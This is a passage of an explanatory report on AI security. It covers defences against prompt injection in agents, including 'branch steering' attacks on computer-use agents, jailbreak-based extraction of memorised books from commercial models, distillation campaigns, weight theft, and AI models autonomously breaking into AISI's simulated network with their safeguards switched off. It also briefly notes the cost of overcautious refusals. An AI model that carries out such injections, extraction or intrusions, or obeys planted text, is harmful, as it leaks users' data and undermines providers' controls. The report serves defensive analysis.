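Dongol proves that such a fence works for every plan if it removes every tool an injection could call, starts no later than the first untrusted text, and stays in place. The computer-checked proof holds for any wording of the attack, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

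The agent has to withdraw the tool before it reads the email. If it waits until just before it looks up the account number, an injection may already have made it send out something else from its memory. David C similarly recommends that a model have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its internal tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while reading a stranger's email. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures can reveal the attack.

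Fences rule out some useful tasks. An agent that loses its sending tool when it opens an email can't reply to that email. Dongol's definition doesn't count this loss, because the twin loses the tool too. A system that refuses every call would count as perfectly secure under this definition, so designers have to measure usefulness separately.

Asking the user for approval can let the agent use the tool again, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the software treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can use that permission to send private data instead. If her approval covers only the exact text, the attacker can't send anything else. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether a secret matches the text she approved, but that is a far smaller leak.

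Dongol considers only leaks, so the proof doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. The theory also leaves out systems of several agents and malicious tool descriptions. It can't be applied to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, including ordinary browser and computer-use agents, because without a fixed plan there is no twin to compare them with.

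### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans before it reads. The agent completed 53.0% of the tasks without information-flow checks and 29.0% with them. The checks stopped about 53% of runs before they started, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input, as in the invoice example.

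The checks added very little measurable security in return. They reduced the number of successful attacks from four, all in the banking tasks, to zero in 949 runs. They may still be useful against the attacks they are designed for, which change the data inside a legitimate plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that evaluations of injection defences have concentrated on attacks that add actions the user never wanted. A fixed plan already stops those attacks. A benchmark with few attacks that change data will therefore show the drawbacks of information-flow checks much more clearly than their benefits.

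CaMeL has more trouble with tasks that cannot be planned from the first request. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, and attributes it to tasks that develop over several turns. The paper's own system, GAAP, lets the agent write its program in several rounds and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. GAAP's structure caused failures in about 4% of all tasks. However, the test assumed that the user would approve every disclosure of data. Real users take time to answer, and some will approve requests they should refuse.

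Another approach keeps a single agent and has it write programs in a language that tracks what each piece of code may access. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocked every AgentDojo injection except one and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In that one case, the user asked for a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, as any sensible policy would. If the user had asked which hotel to book, the same text might have done harm without violating the policy.

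Designers can also apply least privilege, the old principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits the kinds of action an agent may take for each task, which reduces task completion by 8.6 percentage points. Such limits take less work than tracking every piece of data, but they are coarser. In 14 of the problem cases the paper analyses (78%), the attack used the same kind of action as the user's own task. For example, an agent allowed to change a scheduled payment can change it in the attacker's favour.

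Isolating untrusted text is harder in teams of agents, because each agent's output may carry an injection to the next. *Kaer* (2026) lets a planner revise its plan when a step fails, but reports the failure only through fixed templates, so no untrusted text reaches the planner. Kaer was the most secure of the five systems tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about as many tasks as the best version of ControlValve, a rival design that fixes its rules in advance. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it completed the fewest tasks of the five. The templates also exclude details the planner could have used, such as where something is.

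Better arrangements of agents recover some of this loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the connections between agents affect the loss and found that balancing direct communication with isolation reduces it, but only up to a point. Beyond that, designers need rules for when restricted data may safely pass. Someone has to write those rules for each kind of task, and a mistake in one may let an attack through.

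### Agents that use a screen

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. These agents look at a screen and then click and type as a person would, which seems incompatible with a planner that never receives untrusted content. The planner still writes the whole program in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with the expected screen, and the interpreter picks a branch.

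These plans are much longer, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the planned steps never ran. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES, a Microsoft design that consults the planner again at every step while hiding untrusted tool results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

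Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The table shows the system's results on the tasks that each agent had completed without protection.

| Agent | Tasks completed without protection | Completed again on the first attempt | Completed in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS (7 billion parameters) | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
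| OpenCUA (32 billion parameters) | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

Foerster and colleagues emphasise that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but that figure is for Claude with five attempts. With one attempt, it keeps 28%. Five attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked and the failed ones did no harm. The true loss may be larger, because the unprotected agents were limited to 15 steps, and Claude's published score with 50 steps is 58.1% of all tasks, against 37.7% with 15.

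On the other hand, the planner's ability mattered more than the ability of the model that interprets the screen. The planners in this test all date from 2025, and stronger ones should lose less performance. The method can also use what most tasks have in common. Instructions for handling routine situations, such as cookie notices, helped raise UI-TARS's success rate within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%.

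The guarantee is narrower when an agent works by clicking on a screen. An email tool has a recipient field that a policy can check, but a click at some position may close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues left out data policies for this reason and tested an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the quarantined model misreports it and the interpreter takes a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. For example, the agent might mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice and click on it to close it.

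Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and getting a second opinion from another model both failed against some of the attacks, and broader checks interfered with harmless tasks. The attacker can still use only actions already in the plan, and the difficulty of an attack depends on that plan. Misdirecting a routine click may take one false report, while redirecting a bank transfer would take several that fit together. A user can also read the plan before it runs, which is impossible with an agent that decides each step after seeing the last.

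## What can be stolen from a large model?

Prompt injection mostly harms the person whose agent reads the planted text. Other attackers try to steal from the model itself, and may want text it memorised in training, the abilities that customers pay for, or a copy of the weights. An ordinary account can be enough to steal the first two, because both can be obtained from the model's answers.

### Memorised text

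Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each next token of its training text. The model usually improves by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the layout of a contract. But no general pattern predicts a phone number or the exact wording of a novel, so the model can predict such text well only if its weights store it in some form. Text that appears many times in the data is more likely to be stored.

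*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses "memorisation" to mean that the weights encode a particular training sequence and the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that sequence. The usual test, which Google ran on VaultGemma, prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a training sequence and checks whether it outputs the next 50 exactly.

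A single try can miss a lot. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a finer measure, the probability p that the model produces the exact continuation. If each of the 50 tokens has a 99% chance of being right, p is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 90% per token, p is only 0.5%, and one try would almost certainly fail. But someone who tried 500 times would succeed with probability

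1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models, starting from a short passage at the beginning of each book (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel the models reproduced nearly word for word, counting only long unbroken passages.

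| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Harry Potter is also close to the worst case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, and in most of their experiments they still recovered no more than 10% of the text. When they checked in December 2025, 90 days after warning the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and we can't infer from these results how much a model released in late 2026 would reproduce.

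A novel extracted from a model is mainly a copyright problem. Researchers test extraction on novels because they can check the output against the printed text. Someone looking for private records usually doesn't know what text comes before the record and can't easily tell a real phone number from an invented one. That makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which a simple attack made an earlier version of ChatGPT reproduce training data word for word.

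The usual test can also overcount extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that capable models sometimes reproduce text they never trained on, because the prompt already contains it. It proposes measuring the probability the model assigns to similar text from outside the training data, and counting a sequence as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher. This comparison matters most for short or predictable passages. When a model reproduces most of a novel and the attacker supplied only the opening, the result is hard to explain without memorization.

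Developers can automate the search for memorised text before release, because they have the training data and can run the 50-token test on a very large number of passages. Once the model is in use, an output filter can block answers that contain long passages from a list of protected works. This works much better for books than for private details, since nobody has a complete list of private details. Software should also easily notice thousands of slightly different requests to continue the same book, but extracting text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not require such requests. Differential privacy limits what the model can memorise in the first place, but greatly reduces its accuracy.

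### Abilities

Distillation requires only a large number of a model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can distil a model through the same paid interface that other customers use, though most large developers' terms forbid it.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including the first three.

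| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
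| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

A single request in such a campaign looks harmless. It may ask Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of genuine customers also want. The individual accounts don't have to be unusually busy either. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. In a later ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

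Software can detect these campaigns by comparing accounts. In February, Anthropic described near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic worked out who was behind the accounts using IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

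Since then, prompts have become a weaker clue. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. This traffic is as varied as ordinary use because the questions come from real customers. Detectors therefore have to rely more on links between accounts, and the resellers who supply the accounts mix in unrelated customers to hide those links. Banning accounts helps only for a while. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

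Another defence makes the answers less useful for training. A commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic does this. Claude's written reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller, so users see only a summary of it. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the short passages that the model writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The trained models gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

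It also counts a distillation attack as successful with as few as about 10,000 transcripts, if training on them brings a real improvement. That is less than one transcript per account when spread over 24,000 accounts, so the huge campaigns in the table may be the easiest to catch. To connect requests that arrive weeks apart, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who currently have zero-retention agreements.

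Other companies face the same problem. OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025, and Google has published its own tracker of such attacks. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Companies have good reason to cooperate, because a distiller who has trouble copying one model can switch to another. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills after Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model.

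The account counts and attributions are Anthropic's own. The company has an interest in the matter because it competes with these laboratories and supports chip export controls, which it says the campaigns undermine. The detail makes large-scale copying credible. It gives weaker support to Anthropic's further claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved by training on them.

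### One copy of the weights

The provider of a hosted model runs software that filters prompts and answers, keeps logs, limits the number of requests and suspends accounts. None of this software is in the weights, so someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers faces only the refusals that the model learned in training. Further training can remove those refusals cheaply, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to many others.

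A provider that holds the only copy of a model's weights can contain unauthorised access, but it loses that ability if the weights are stolen. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from the general public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, which was possible because the contractors did not have the weights.

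The best-known framework for protecting weights comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real targets. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each.

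| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
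| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

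The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. A large model can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move far more data than the model's written answers contain. Moving two terabytes through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take 23 days, and monitoring software would have that long to detect the unusual traffic. Some of RAND's experts thought such bandwidth limits extremely useful, but others called them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate work. RAND also recommends honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has reason to open. An alert from one is therefore much less likely to be false than an alert about heavy traffic.

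Developers are still well short of SL5. In 2025, Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for sensitive access, to stop attackers other than states. According to its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of software flaws, and no leading developer could yet stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That may slightly overrate Anthropic, because RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 must stop. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry.

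The risk report also predicts that the problem will get harder. Developers keep adding data centres, not all of them equally secure, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Better protection against distillation also makes stealing the weights more attractive, because it makes copying a model through its interface harder.

### An intrusion and an arrest

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*),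 which cites the Washington Post. The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached any weights, model code or customer conversations. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days unsuccessfully attacking Anthropic's own software. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the access the same day.

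Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, since weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have something to gain. Cathedral, for instance, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the report at the newspaper's request and considered the problem real and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

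The intrusion shows that a company's suppliers can be its weak point, and RAND had listed attacks through suppliers among its categories. It is little evidence of how hard the weights would have been to reach. Chats about advanced models may also be valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas, and it lists 44 ways to steal them.

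ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, arrested in the same month, with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. Officials called it an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. According to the complaint, as summarised in Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026), staff found the recorder on September 30, about two days after it was installed in a room used by executives. Limits on outgoing network traffic can't stop a person from carrying a recorder out of the building.

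## Why automate the defence, and what do the sceptics say?

Software can't stop someone from carrying a recorder into a conference room. Most attacks on a model, however, arrive as text or network traffic, which software can check before anyone reads it. The case for leaving more of this work to software rests on five premises:

- Attacks happen faster than people can review them.
- There is too much traffic for people to read.
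- The possible inputs are too varied for hand-written rules.
- Attackers improve whenever models do.
- Defenders have advantages that automation can use, such as access to the model's internals and large amounts of computing power.

Most of the evidence comes from attacks on company networks. AI developers keep their model weights on such networks too, but a premise that holds for networks may not hold for the models themselves, and vice versa.

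### From Google's framework to the UK's plans

One of the six elements of Google's 2023 Secure AI Framework is to "automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats". Google reasons that adversaries will probably use AI to increase their impact, so defenders should use it to respond quickly and at a reasonable cost. This reasoning applies to any security incident, whether or not it involves an AI model.

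The framework's other elements include familiar measures, such as extending existing protections to AI systems. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* likewise treats access control and network security as essential with or without AI. It also describes how automation can cause the harm it should prevent. A bug in software that labels training data can mislabel examples just as a malicious person would, which is a form of data poisoning.

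In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on applying the idea to national defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. In June, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) described efforts to test leading models in the government's own cyber defence, because simulations give only a limited understanding of real conditions. In July, the NCSC warned that AI could shift the balance towards attackers, as Futurescot reported, and set out plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents.

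### Are attacks too fast for people?

For decades, some attacks have spread too fast for people to respond. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, gives examples in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

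Attacks in which a person works through a company's network are slower, but they are speeding up. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he sees little evidence that AI is the cause. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply to his article, objects that from November 2021 anyone could use GPT-3 without joining a waiting list, which shortens the period without generative AI by a year.

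Whatever the cause, the premise holds for many attacks on networks and for AI models in ordinary use. A chatbot answers within seconds, so nobody can approve each answer before the user sees it. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, a problem raised in the guidance covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

But the speed of attacks only rules out having a person review every case. It doesn't show that another AI model should do the reviewing. Limits on an agent's permissions, for example, work however fast the attack is.

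### The December 2026 test

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI had left a weakness for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in this one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its design.

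| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, but an attacker who failed would only have to try again. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools instead of only applying known techniques, behaviour it hadn't seen in its earlier test networks.

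Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions or responding to them. An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. This put them roughly where an attacker already inside the network would start, though without any passwords. The systems also lacked recent security patches.

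The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might improve them.

Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one. The median run took 15.4 hours, so a team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would usually have more than half a day to respond.

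The test is therefore strong evidence that skilled attacks have become cheap, though only weak evidence that attacks have become too fast for people to respond to. At $168 each, attacks on 100 similar networks would cost less than $17,000. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four full-time employees for each network. Most organisations can't afford that, even if people could respond in time.

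### Volume and variety

Hutchins estimates that an empty web server connected to the internet would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. Most are background noise from old attacks, and conventional software can deal with them. The number of alerts is a harder problem for people. Companies that turn on every available alert overwhelm their security analysts, who then reach the real intrusion too late. Adding AI detectors makes this worse unless software also resolves some of the cases they flag.

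Large AI providers have even more to read. A single campaign, Alibaba's distillation campaign against Claude, produced over 151 million exchanges in three months. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take one person about 630 years of full-time work. Reading a sample wouldn't help much against rare attacks. If staff read one exchange in 10,000, an attacker who sent ten harmful requests would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample. Software has to read the exchanges first, although people can still judge the few it selects.

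The premise about variety holds for the text that enters a model. In a summary of its framework, Google expected organisations to adapt the defences they already had against attacks such as SQL injection. But David C argues that the main defence against SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. A list of forbidden phrases also fails as soon as someone rewords the request.

Fixed rules are poor at recognising harmful text, but they work better on networks. According to Hutchins, attackers who get inside follow much the same routes through most networks. Some of the alerts they trigger, such as those for the theft of stored passwords, are rarely false, so a simple rule can act on them immediately. Fixed rules can also limit what harmful text makes an agent do, because software can block a payment without understanding the text that led to it.

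### Do attackers improve whenever models do?

The models' abilities are improving quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke into an easier, undefended AISI network in three of ten attempts. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* cites an AISI estimate that the length of cyber operations that models can reliably carry out alone doubles about every five months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two successive OpenAI models on tasks involving real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks, which formed a separate group.

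These abilities become a threat only when attackers can obtain and use them. In early September, Hutchins believed that most criminals hadn't adopted generative AI, because they could buy ready-made hacking services and their existing methods already worked. He also calculated that each successful attack by Mythos Preview in AISI's April test had cost $8,000 to $42,000, more than it would cost to hire people. Sanabria agreed in part in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), writing that attackers were using AI where it worked well, as in phishing messages and copied websites. But Sanabria saw no increase in attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

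flyingpenguin disputes this evidence. Only about forty approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, so its price told readers little about what criminals would pay. The reply also cites session logs, published in June, of an amateur who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least fourteen companies. And nobody else can check Hutchins's impression of what criminals do, which comes from his own years of monitoring them.

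Both of Hutchins's claims soon became outdated. In the December test, the median cost was about a fiftieth of his lower figure, on a much harder network. In November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). This rise contradicts Hutchins's account of how few attackers use AI, but the agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, which supports his advice.

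The premise is only half true for AI models. A better model can write better attacks on other models, but the developer also replaces the model under attack. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These figures may overstate the newer model's resistance if attackers develop methods that the tests don't include. Still, a company's network gets no comparable improvement when a new model comes out.

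### What only the defender has

The provider of a hosted model can examine the model's internal activity, connect conversations from the same account and change how the model behaves, while an outside attacker mostly sees only answers. For example, OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and its monitoring of those accounts uses more context. A network's owner has a similar advantage because an intruder has to act on machines the owner controls, where software can record and restrict each step.

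A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of this advantage.

Computing power is a less certain advantage. Developers have far more of it than most attackers, but a defence has to cover every user and every kind of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on one. In Howe and colleagues' experiments with a model of fixed size, the attacker gained when both sides kept doubling the computing power they used.

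Developers can also give defenders better tools than the public gets. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers vetted defenders less restricted models in two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The higher tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower tier removes the filters around Sol, but that version still answered only 2%. Defenders keep this advantage until attackers obtain a comparable model, for example through theft, distillation or an open release.

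### Hutchins on prevention

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the consultancy Booz Allen, urges the United States to move faster on "machine-speed" defence. Hutchins regards such language as marketing. He accepts that attacks are fast, but denies that defenders need AI to stop them.

Part of his argument is that responding to an alert can take days. An analyst has to check it, someone has to declare an incident, and other departments may have to agree before anyone disconnects a machine or resets a password. AI can shorten the first step, but if the remaining steps take 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, even an instant analysis comes too late.

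Hutchins would rather use defences that don't have to detect or outrun the attacker, so that speed gives the attacker no advantage. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps stored passwords and other login secrets in a protected area that an intruder can't read. Another, LAPS, gives each machine its own administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't unlock the other machines. Companies can also stop machines from connecting to each other when they have no reason to.

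Zero Energy tested this advice only in part. The network had several protections of this kind, including a separate workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic, and the models still got past them. But AISI had turned off Credential Guard, Hutchins's main example, because it didn't work well in the simulation, so the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped the models. The models also did original research, which counts against his claim that AI only automates techniques that people have already documented.

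Hutchins also worries that executives will buy AI monitoring and put off this basic work. He bases this on experience, and nobody in the debate offers figures on how often it happens. The evidence that the basic work still matters is stronger. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the December result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes how models from four developers had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

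Automation can be part of basic security. Few large organisations could install every patch within hours without it. Hutchins himself wants software to disconnect a machine and lock its accounts as soon as certain alerts appear, without waiting for a person. A company can easily reconnect a machine that was disconnected by mistake, but it can't undo a ransomware attack. He objects to letting a slow and sometimes inaccurate language model make such decisions when a fixed rule would do.

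How far his argument applies to AI depends on the attack. It applies fully to weight theft, because the thief has to get through an ordinary network. It also applies to much of prompt injection, where the equivalent of Credential Guard is keeping private data and powerful tools away from an agent that reads untrusted text.

The argument is weakest for jailbreaks. Users come to a chatbot for its knowledge, and a developer can't withhold everything that might be misused without making the product much less useful. Each answer therefore has to be judged acceptable or not, and requests arrive so quickly and in such volume that software has to do most of the judging.

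### Chismon on unequal problems

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders because of the kind of work each side does. His September NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacker has to find out whether a piece of code works, while a defender may have to persuade several departments to accept an interruption to their work.

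Martin's September article sets out the rest of the argument. Attackers get a clear signal when they succeed, because the code either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often get no signal, because a quiet week may mean either that the defences worked or that nobody noticed the intruder.

Mistakes are also usually worse for the defender. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that people are using. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a bad firewall rule can halt part of the business. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a botched defence that does the same, except that they could complain to the defender.

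Hutchins adds that a defending agent has more to work out than an attacking one. The defender has to find out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether the response worked, while keeping services running and obeying the law.

Chismon doesn't oppose automated defence, and his own agency is building Cyber Shield. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and warns organisations not to neglect ordinary security while they wait for something better. His argument is strongest for responses that interrupt a live service and weaker for finding and fixing software flaws, because a developer can test a repair on a copy and see whether the attack still works. Organisations can also reduce the political problem by agreeing in advance which actions software may take.

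AI providers avoid some of these difficulties. Withholding one answer usually does far less harm than shutting down a company's network, and a single company controls the model. The provider can also test a change before releasing it. OpenAI, for instance, checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. Attackers sometimes can't tell whether they have succeeded. Someone who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions may not know whether they are correct, though someone who redirects a payment will know whether the money arrived.

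But a provider that makes a shared model refuse too much affects far more people than one company's staff. It may also misjudge its mistakes, because customers will complain about refusals, while the people protected by a correct refusal will rarely hear about it.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

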